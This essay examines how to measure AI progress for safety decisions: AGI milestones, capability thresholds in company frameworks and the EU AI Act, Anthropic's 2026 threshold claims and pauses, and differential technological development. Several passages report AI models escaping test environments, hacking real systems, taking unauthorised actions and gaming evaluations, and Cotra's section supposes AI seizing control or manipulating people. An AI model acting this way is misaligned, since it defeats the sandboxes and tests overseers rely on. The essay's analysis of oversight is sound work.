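A plan to tighten safety measures on reaching AGI works only if the company can recognise AGI when it arrives and if its arrival changes what the company should do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that either condition holds. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argued that AGI would not mark a sudden change in the properties of AI systems or in their effects on the world, and that businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to act differently if a company declared that it had built AGI.

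### The case against AGI as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and the bomb affected the war immediately. They expect AGI's effects to take longer to appear, and they expect people to disagree about whether a system is AGI. When they wrote, OpenAI had just released its o3 model, which some commentators called AGI and others considered a marginal improvement.

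They expect no immediate effect because diffusion, the process by which people and organisations take up a technology, is slow. Before AI can change an industry, someone has to build useful products, train staff, reorganise the work and settle the legal questions. This took decades with electricity and computing. Their longer paper, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which were transformative but "normal". On this view, a country that reached AGI six months before its rival would gain little, because a few months hardly matter in a process that lasts decades.

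Narayanan and Kapoor's other premise is that capability is different from power. A system's power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on what people allow. However capable an AI system is, it cannot do a medical researcher's whole job if nobody lets it run experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea that people can no longer stay in control once AI passes a critical level of capability. They think people can choose to keep AI under supervision at any level, and they expect business incentives and regulation to favour that choice.

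The point about diffusion is much more convincing for productive uses than for harmful ones, because attackers face fewer obstacles than hospitals do when adopting a tool like the flaw-finder.

Incidents in the summer of 2026 complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from several leading companies escaped internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards for the tests, and that in one case an outside evaluator's environment was misconfigured. Nobody had decided to give the models that much power, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply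 that people had designed the environment badly. A more capable model can do more with the same mistake, so control probably becomes harder as capability rises, even if there is no point at which it becomes impossible.

By November 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani had founded STABL, a research organisation that studies how society can adapt to AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think how quickly AI has effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, but they want to change the institutions that cause the delay. For example, if AI can design drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they ask whether the trials could be faster.

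They also take seriously the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, and plan to test regularly for early signs of it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They write that it "must become central", partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Such availability limits what any company's threshold can achieve. If a threshold leads one company to withhold a model that finds software flaws, another developer can still release a similar model six months later. A hospital that has repaired its software has some protection from both.

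### Two milestones that might matter more

Someone could accept all this about AGI and still think that a different milestone would call for action, most obviously AI that automates AI research. It could have an effect before spreading through the economy, because the company that built it would be the first to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly conceded this in 2025. They expected bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing power and the slow collection of real-world data, to limit any acceleration. But they acknowledged that they could be wrong and that the effects might then include sudden jumps, so they considered early warning systems important. They added that no definition of AGI captures this milestone, since a company could have AGI without self-improving AI or the reverse.

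Automated research also calls for a definite response. A company can restrict which models its own researchers use without waiting for anyone else to act. But this milestone is still open to the objection that nobody can see when it has arrived. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes automated research as a broad spectrum. At one end are mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, for which Anthropic, where Dario Amodei is chief executive, has used models for years. At the other end, models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

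People have drawn the line on this spectrum in different places. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's policy is based on the speed of progress instead. AI can automate a large share of research work without speeding up research by as much. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people work for 40 and wait for 60 while chips run the experiments. If AI did all the people's work instantly, the project would still take 60 days, so research would be only 1.67 times as fast.

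Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a more distant milestone, the "self-sufficient AI population", in a January 2026 essay on the EA Forum. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, make new chips and eventually find substitutes for materials that ran out. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

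This definition handles the distinction between capability and power well because it counts both. If people still built and maintained all the power stations, the AI population might not be self-sufficient, however clever the models were. Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage. The definition also brings out a real disagreement about the speed of adoption. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, but they are describing the whole economy, where there are many more reasons for delay.

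The milestone is clearly relevant to one danger, since AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But it would come far too late to serve as a trigger for safety measures, and Cotra warns against waiting for it. AI systems might take control while still relying on people for physical work, or might manipulate or force people into building what they needed. The milestone would also be hard to recognize, because Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. The idea of self-sufficiency is more useful for deciding what to watch for, such as a model that tries to secure its own computing power.

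### How a threshold for a specific danger works

Most safety frameworks avoid both AGI and self-sufficiency. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific dangerous ability at which a developer must have safeguards in place. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. For a biological weapon, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The company names a harm, in this case an attack that kills a large number of people.
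2. It chooses an ability that would make the harm more likely, such as helping a person with little training to produce the weapon.
3. It tests for that ability. Evaluators might ask one group of novices to plan the work with only the internet and a second group to plan it with the model as well, and have experts mark the plans.
4. It decides in advance which result requires which safeguards, and applies them before release.

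Suppose the experts give the first group 20% of the marks and the second group 50%. Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on the company's wording. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes an Anthropic threshold meant to identify models that could "substantially increase" someone's ability to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. A 30-point gain might be substantial, or it might mean little if even the better plans would fail in a laboratory.

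Anthropic applied the safeguards for this threshold when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after internal tests found that the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices. It strengthened its defences against theft of the model and added filters to block dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took extra precautions in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. Treating an unclear result as a reason to act is a cautious way to use a threshold.

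Such a rule combines two units of progress. The company singles out one danger, as the security specialist would, but acts when a model reaches a level of ability, as the manager would. The test doesn't measure defences outside the company. If every firm that makes DNA to order began checking its customers, the same model would become less dangerous, but its score would stay the same. Sarma and colleagues recommend judging new capabilities by whether they alter the balance between attackers and defenders, or the effectiveness of existing safeguards. That trigger would be closer to the specialist's unit but much harder to test.

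### Company frameworks and the EU's computing threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and for harmful manipulation. The company also sets lower alert levels to warn its evaluators before a model reaches a critical level.

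The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold that developers can calculate. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

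| Framework | What counts as crossing the line | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026), AI research | AI doubles the pace of progress, or could replace all research staff | Monitor its own development more closely, test alignment and report on risks |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A model reaches High or Critical in a named area of danger | Have safeguards before release, or during development if Critical |
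| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A model reaches a critical level in a named area of danger | Strengthen security and limit misuse |
| EU AI Act | Training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents |

A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion values and 15 trillion fragments comes to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just under the threshold, and one with 120 billion values comes to about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over it. This estimate is useful because a developer can make it before training starts, when no one can yet test the model.

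Computing power is a weak proxy for danger. Models on either side of the EU's threshold could be equally good at finding software flaws, and a model well above the threshold might be bad at finding them. Bengio and colleagues point out that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. The computing power customers use this way doesn't count toward the EU's total. The Commission can partly make up for these problems by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, or by moving the threshold.

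Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks that ability. Companies may also set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes AI that delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. Anthropic's corresponding threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress.

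### Late tests and revised lines

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has crossed a capability threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a year must bring as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace. AI, as opposed to extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

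In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it.

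*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Because the range extends to both sides of two, the estimate can't firmly establish whether a threshold of two has been crossed. Outsiders can do little to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

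On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on an acceleration it only expects. This is reasonable, since benchmarks cannot show that research has become faster until the research is done, and Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder to check than a test result, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

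Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and examine its models' alignment more systematically. It lists stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them if other companies don't.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. The argument may be right, but Anthropic could equally have made it at the time of the promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the change wrote that such commitments had always been meant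 to lead to regulation and always included escape clauses. A critic could point to the earlier wording, under which a company would delay development "if needed" until safeguards were ready.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records further changes in August to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Companies need to be able to replace bad tests, but when a company changes a threshold just as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or given in to competition. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness, because OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

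Anthropic also sets deadlines for particular safeguards, regardless of what its models can do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 target to build, by 1 January 2027, a system that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic met the target in October. The unit of progress here is a protective technology, although finding more weaknesses helps only if the company fixes them.

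### Amodei's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several precautions that went beyond what the policy required. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

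The training delay and the release pause had different causes, though some coverage conflated them. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's full explanation of the training delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision, and he does not mention the AI research threshold, although Anthropic had declared it met earlier that month. Anthropic paused the release because a safeguard failed a check. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

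| Measure | Trigger | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | A higher standard for the next generation | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Release pause | Filters that fell short of the standard | When the filters are good enough |
| Wait before research use | Completion of a model that advances the frontier | After 14 days |

None of these measures depended on anyone declaring AGI. The release pause is the closest to an ordinary capability threshold, but Anthropic's finding was that the protection was inadequate. The training delay came before there was a model to test, so the company had to act on the capabilities it expected the model to have. The 14-day wait requires a judgement about whether a model advances the frontier, but not a finding that it is dangerous.

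An earlier pause at Anthropic had a much more visible cause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, came to light in late July. Axios adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning. Those criteria made it clearer when the pause would end than the condition "if we are not satisfied", which leaves the January decision to Anthropic's judgement.

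A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the November delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished training some models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. No public evidence rules this out. But Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that improve its models to alignment, security and related work. The reassignment is harder to explain as routine, and it leaves fewer people improving models even if the training schedule barely changes.

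Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect on safety. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and improvements found in December can still go into a model that starts training in January. Amodei accepts that this will recover some of the lost time, "but far from all" of it. He is presumably thinking of when the next model will be ready, which could be weeks later even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

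The 14-day wait may have a larger effect, though it looks more modest, because it applies again to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that maintaining it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends for legislation, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule covers even small improvements to a company's models.

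Amodei also wants the law to slow development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a proposal to block the training or deployment of models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to limiting companies' computing power for AI research but prefers thresholds because they give companies a reason to develop safer technology. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power, and doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements about which models to block while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A regulator enforcing such a limit would have to count chips and check how companies used them, but wouldn't have to decide whether 1.97 was close enough to a threshold of two. However, the limit would hold back a company with excellent safeguards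 as much as one with none.

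## Differential technological development: choosing which technology comes first

Differential technological development (DTD) means slowing down technologies that raise a risk and speeding up those that lower it, so that protection arrives first. A legal limit on computing power, by contrast, would slow the search for better protection along with everything else. Someone who adopts this unit of progress tracks the gap between a danger and its defence, and doesn't count a year that brings both equally closer as an improvement.

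The philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development in 2002, in a survey of the ways humanity could destroy itself, but the practice is much older. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces it to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves.

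### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that nobody can reliably prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money. The world has many independent powers and little surveillance, so someone will violate any ban, especially if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. The ozone layer can survive a few illegal producers of the chemicals that damage it, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology is Bostrom's main example, tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild and destroy the living world.

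Governments and funders who cannot stop a technology can still change how fast it develops, and so perhaps which of two technologies comes first. Bostrom therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In nanotechnology, defences should be in place before many powers can build the weapons, because a secret that many people share is very hard to keep. In biology, vaccines, drugs and sensors should come before new biological weapons.

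On this account, a development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral, unless it happens in a country "we identify as responsible". In that case, Bostrom welcomes the lead it gives that country over potential enemies. This exception is awkward, since most governments would consider their own country responsible.

Sandberg's history of bans supports the claim that people get around them. American export controls failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code crosses borders easily, and decades of drug enforcement have not stopped chemists from inventing new drugs. But some bans have held fairly well. Governments agreed in 1995 to prohibit blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle, and they have kept chemical weapons much rarer than they could be. Sandberg concludes that a ban can work if the technology needs large and visible equipment, if few people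 want it, or if a single authority makes and enforces the decision.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. Locks won't stop a determined burglar, but they are still worth having. Nielsen's point fits Bostrom's own argument, because an imperfect ban that delays a weapon by five years gives defenders five more years to prepare.

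Slowing a technology can also mean using force. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. In his scenario, other laboratories are about to catch up, and self-copying weapons are much easier to design than a defence against them. He would have governments restrict and monitor such machines until the defence is ready. If a country refused to take part and persuasion failed, he would accept a pre-emptive attack on it.

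### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom includes superintelligence in his list of technologies worth speeding up. He writes that it has its own dangers, but that humanity will have to face them at some point anyway. A superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up all work in nanotechnology, which would shorten the period between the first dangerous nanomachines and an adequate defence, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom therefore wants superintelligence first. He allows a possible exception if copying human brains into computers would be a better way to reach it, because nanotechnology would make the copying much easier.

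Even if the danger from superintelligence is unavoidable, preparation could reduce it, which would weaken Bostrom's reason for hurrying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence brings a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology brings a 10% risk if people face it alone but only 2% if a superintelligence helps them. The total risk is then about 12% if superintelligence comes first and 19% if nanotechnology does. But if researchers could use the extra time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 2%, the total with nanotechnology first would also be about 12%, and that reason would disappear.

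Nielsen raises a different doubt, that a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. *Differential technological development: some early thinking* applied a simple model to survey results and found that faster AI could easily reduce humanity's exposure to the most extreme risks overall. But the result depended heavily on a few numbers that are very hard to estimate, and other reasonable guesses would reverse it.

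Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as DTD. He wonders whether such judgements simply follow public worry, which in 2002 was more about nanotechnology than AI. But he now finds it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop some defences. Bostrom judged technologies one at a time by their effects on risk, and still concluded that people should reach superintelligence, one of the most general capability milestones, early. Changing the unit of progress therefore may not settle the field's direction.

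### From technologies to ideas

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon broadened the idea to "differential intellectual progress", which covers science and philosophy as well as technology. Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, quotes their recommendation that work on AI safety should "outpace our progress on the problems of AI capability". Tomasik adds social science, international institutions and education that encourages people to consider other points of view. These could make an arms race less likely, and Tomasik thinks they would help people with very different values, because hurried developers neglect everyone's interests, including their own.

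Tomasik suspects that faster technological progress does more harm than good overall, though with many exceptions. If people in the Middle Ages had developed technology fast enough to be close to building general AI, their laws and beliefs would also have improved quickly, but probably by less than they did over the following centuries. On this view, the important measure is how much wisdom a society gains for each step in technology. Slow growth may increase that amount, much as crystals that grow slowly have fewer defects.

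Tomasik also gives arguments against slowing down. Conditions for cooperation are fairly good now and could get worse during a delay, for example through a new cold war, and growth itself may make countries more peaceful. If only careful people slow down, careless people are more likely to finish first.

Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The online introduction *Differential technological development* quotes his "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. Scientists sometimes use a similar claim to argue that cutting their funding is futile because someone else will do the work. Bostrom observes that they almost never use it to turn down more funding. He also argues that the conjecture is compatible with DTD, since a technology's effects depend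 partly on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

Believing the conjecture can still make matters worse. Suppose a weapon would slightly benefit the country that invents it but do more harm to the world. If every government expects another to build the weapon anyway, each has a reason to build it first and collect the benefit. Bostrom's 2019 restatement of DTD focuses especially on technologies that raise existential risk and on those that reduce it, whether the risk comes from nature or from other technologies.

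### Four kinds of technology

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a framework for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. They modelled it on climate policy, in which governments supported low-emission technologies to limit the harm from existing ones. The framework divides technologies into four categories, which they define in their announcement of the paper, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*. Most of the examples in the table come from Sandberg, a co-author.

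| Category | Effect | Example from energy | Other example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm, or could cause a catastrophe | Coal-fired power stations | Methods for making a virus spread more easily |
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm | Equipment that captures a power station's carbon | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk without modifying the risky technology | Sea walls | Vaccines against a whole family of viruses |
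| Substitute | Offers similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | Wildlife vaccines that don't spread by themselves, in place of ones that do |

The category affects whose help a funder needs. A town can build a sea wall without the power company's help, but carbon capture requires the company to install it. The people whose help is needed may resist. Sandberg recounts that the American military resented the locks meant to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, was slow to introduce them, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

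The boundary between safety and defensive technologies is not always clear. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic car unchanged, but someone who treats the whole vehicle as the technology would call them safety technologies. This difference rarely matters in practice, since both kinds make driving safer. Confusing a risk-increasing technology with a defensive one would matter much more.

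Sandbrink and colleagues became more modest about the framework. They first proposed it as a "responsible innovation principle", but in the revised version it is "one lens" for generating options, which regulators should then assess more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), drops the name DTD.

### When people can change the order

Sandbrink and colleagues say differential technological development requires that someone can anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and that someone can change when it arrives relative to other technologies. They find that both are sometimes possible.

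According to Sandberg, a technology's dangers are easiest to anticipate when they follow from its defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that one would be more destructive than a chemical bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Dangers are also easier to anticipate if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, because people can learn from early versions.

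Even specialists with strong reasons to be careful can miss a danger. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that did not reflect radar. Military censors saw no need to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book when designing a stealth bomber.

Delaying a technology is harder when more people are involved. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, Sandbrink and colleagues write that delay may be difficult unless "a single or a handful of coordinating actors" lead the work. Sandberg illustrates the problem with 20 laboratories that could each release an organism that would do more harm than good. If each laboratory has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this, the chance that at least one releases it is 88%.

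Protective work benefits from the same arithmetic. If each of 20 funders has a 10% chance of seeing the merit of a new vaccine, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pay for it.

Solar power is Sandberg's best example of speeding up a technology. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings would cut it to about a ninth. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also sped up technologies, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race, so they are poor models for a research funder.

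Sandberg expects extra money to help most in neglected fields that already have a working technical core. The protective technology should act directly on the danger, and people should be able to agree on whether it works. Technologies with many indirect effects are poor candidates, as are general-purpose ones such as AI.

Changing the order can still help after a harmful technology has spread, as Sandbrink and colleagues point out in their announcement. Solar power, for example, became cheap long after coal was in use everywhere. New encryption methods are an example of better timing. Cryptographers designed them to withstand quantum computers that could break most older encryption, before such computers existed. A bank that hasn't installed the new methods is still unprotected, however, so Bostrom asks for defences that people have deployed, not just invented.

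### How much the order can matter

Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and its defence in year 14. In each year between, there is a 5% chance of disaster. The world is exposed in years 10, 11, 12 and 13, and has a 95% chance of getting through each, so the total risk is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%$$

Two science policies could reduce this risk. The first doubles the speed of everything, so the danger arrives in year 5 and the defence in year 7, leaving two exposed years and a risk of about 9.8%. The second keeps the danger's arrival date the same but brings the defence forward by three years, to year 11, leaving one exposed year and a risk of 5%.

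| Schedule | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Exposed years | Total risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 18.5% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 | 9.8% |
| Defence three years earlier | Year 10 | Year 11 | 1 | 5.0% |
| Danger three years later | Year 13 | Year 14 | 1 | 5.0% |
| Everything twice as fast, and 10% risk a year | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 | 19.0% |
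| Defence three years earlier, danger two years earlier | Year 8 | Year 11 | 3 | 14.3% |

Doubling the speed of all science would presumably cost far more than speeding up one defence, and it reduces the risk by less. It still reduces the risk here, because it shortens the dangerous period along with everything else. This may surprise people who think of differential technological development as an argument for caution.

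This benefit depends on the chance of disaster being fixed per calendar year. That might hold if the danger came from a few people who try something terrible at a steady rate. But if faster science also lets attackers try twice as often, the yearly risk rises to about 10%, and the total risk comes to 19%, slightly more than at the original speed.

The case for hurrying the defence also rests on a weak assumption, that work on protection does not help attackers. To make a vaccine, researchers may have to learn and publish how a virus evades the immune system. If their work brought the danger forward by two years, most of the benefit would disappear, and at three years none would be left.

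The calculation also assumes the defence is perfect and that everyone has it in the year it arrives. If it stops only four attacks in five, a 1% risk remains each year, which adds up to about 39% over the following 50 years. That is more than the risk during the original four-year gap, so improving the defence would matter more than having three extra years of protection.

Finally, the defence might come from somewhere else. If an unrelated breakthrough ended the danger in year 12, the original and doubled schedules would each have two exposed years, so general acceleration would gain nothing. If the breakthrough came in year 9, the original schedule would carry no risk, and doubling the speed of the science behind the danger would create two exposed years. Hurrying the defence by three years would at worst waste money.

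### Whether faster science favours defenders

In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could keep useful technologies separate from harmful ones for long. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes his view that it is never possible to "separate the lions from the lambs", and that any such separation would break down within a decade. Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, replies that a few years' separation could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society.

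Because sorting technologies is hard, one alternative is to speed up science as a whole. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that general progress often produces defences that nobody planned. Cheap vaccines or better protective equipment might protect against bioterrorism as well as strict laboratory surveillance would, and a richer society can afford more safety of every kind. But Paul Christiano, quoted in *Differential technological development*, thinks speed matters much less than direction in the long run. If the world of 1800 had been replaced with that of 1900, that century would have been more pleasant, but afterwards the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

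Clancy offers a simple model in which faster science helps defenders even though nobody chooses between technologies. The stock of technological capabilities grows by a fraction *g* each year. Large organisations, such as governments, can afford each new capability at once. Small groups have to wait *T* years until it becomes cheap. A share *s* of capabilities is useful for defence and a share *o* for attack. Only small groups attack, and large organisations defend. The ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is then

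$$\frac{\text{defensive}}{\text{offensive}} = \frac{s}{o}(1+g)^T$$

Suppose that *s* and *o* are equal and that small groups are 20 years behind. If capabilities grow by 2% a year, defenders have 1.49 times as much capability as attackers. At 4% a year, they have 2.19 times as much, because more progress happens during the same 20-year lead. The ratio rises with *g* even if science produces far more weapons than protections, though it starts from a lower level.

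Clancy then asks what happens if AI gives small groups immediate access to a fraction *x* of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{s}{o\left(\frac{1-x}{(1+g)^T} + x\right)}$$

Clancy's paper prints 1 where the last *x* stands here, but *x* is what follows from the definitions.

| Fraction that small groups get at once | Ratio at 2% growth | Ratio at 4% growth |
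|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| Half | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The defenders' advantage comes entirely from the delay. If small groups get every technology immediately, faster science doesn't change the ratio. The ratio can also stay about the same if faster science shortens the delay. If growth doubles from 2% to 4% and the delay halves from 20 years to 10, the ratio is 1.48, almost exactly what it was before. Clancy holds the delay, *T*, fixed, but faster science produces cheaper equipment and better software, so there is reason to expect some shortening.

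The model also fails if the attacker is a large organisation. A government with a biological weapons programme doesn't have to wait 20 years for anything, so the ratio against it is just *s*/*o*, whatever the speed of science. A better ratio also doesn't necessarily mean less danger. If defenders go from 100 capabilities to 1,000 while attackers go from 50 to 400, the ratio improves from 2 to 2.5, but there are eight times as many ways to attack. Where a single successful attack would be fatal, as with Bostrom's self-copying machines, the number of ways to attack may matter more than the ratio.

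Clancy's estimates suggest that the improvement is too small to settle the matter. They concern engineered pandemics, and assume that an extra year's worth of science brings the dangerous period forward by a year. The extra science would then have to cut the yearly risk by about 2% to lower the risk of extinction. A year of science has typically cut ordinary risks of death by about 0.26%, roughly an eighth as much. Clancy also worries that if the defence comes from another field, such as AI, a philanthropist who speeds up biology might give terrorists new weapons before the protection exists.

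The outlook is better if science also ends the dangerous period sooner, as in the schedule that doubles the speed of everything. Clancy has some evidence for this. Researchers have responded quickly to new diseases, and about one in twenty scientific papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. In a large forecasting tournament, experts' answers implied that the yearly chance of a severe engineered pandemic would fall from 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13% in the second half of the century. The tournament's superforecasters, generalists with good records on short-term questions, expected much lower risks and only a slight fall. Neither group said how much of the fall would be due to science.

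Clancy puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%, but admits that such precision is "a bit of a fiction". Clancy multiplies three rough guesses: a 25% chance that the experts are right about the scale of the danger, a 50% chance that new discoveries still affect when the danger begins, and a 50% chance that science can't shorten it. Clancy acknowledges that a small chance of an enormous loss could still outweigh a likely benefit.

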